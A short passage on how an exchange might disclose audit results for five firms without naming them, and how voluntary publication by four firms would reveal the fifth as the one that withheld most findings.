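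Replacing names with letters would not hide the firms' identities for long in a group this small. The exchange could instead give members the full table and publish only the best, middle and worst figures in each column. The public would learn that some firm had failed to send 7 of the 10 findings in its sample, but not which one. Each firm could also publish its own row, with the auditor confirming the figures. A would have an obvious reason to do so, and B, C and D might follow to show that they were not the firm that had withheld 7 findings. If all four published, the public could infer that it was E, even if E published nothing.
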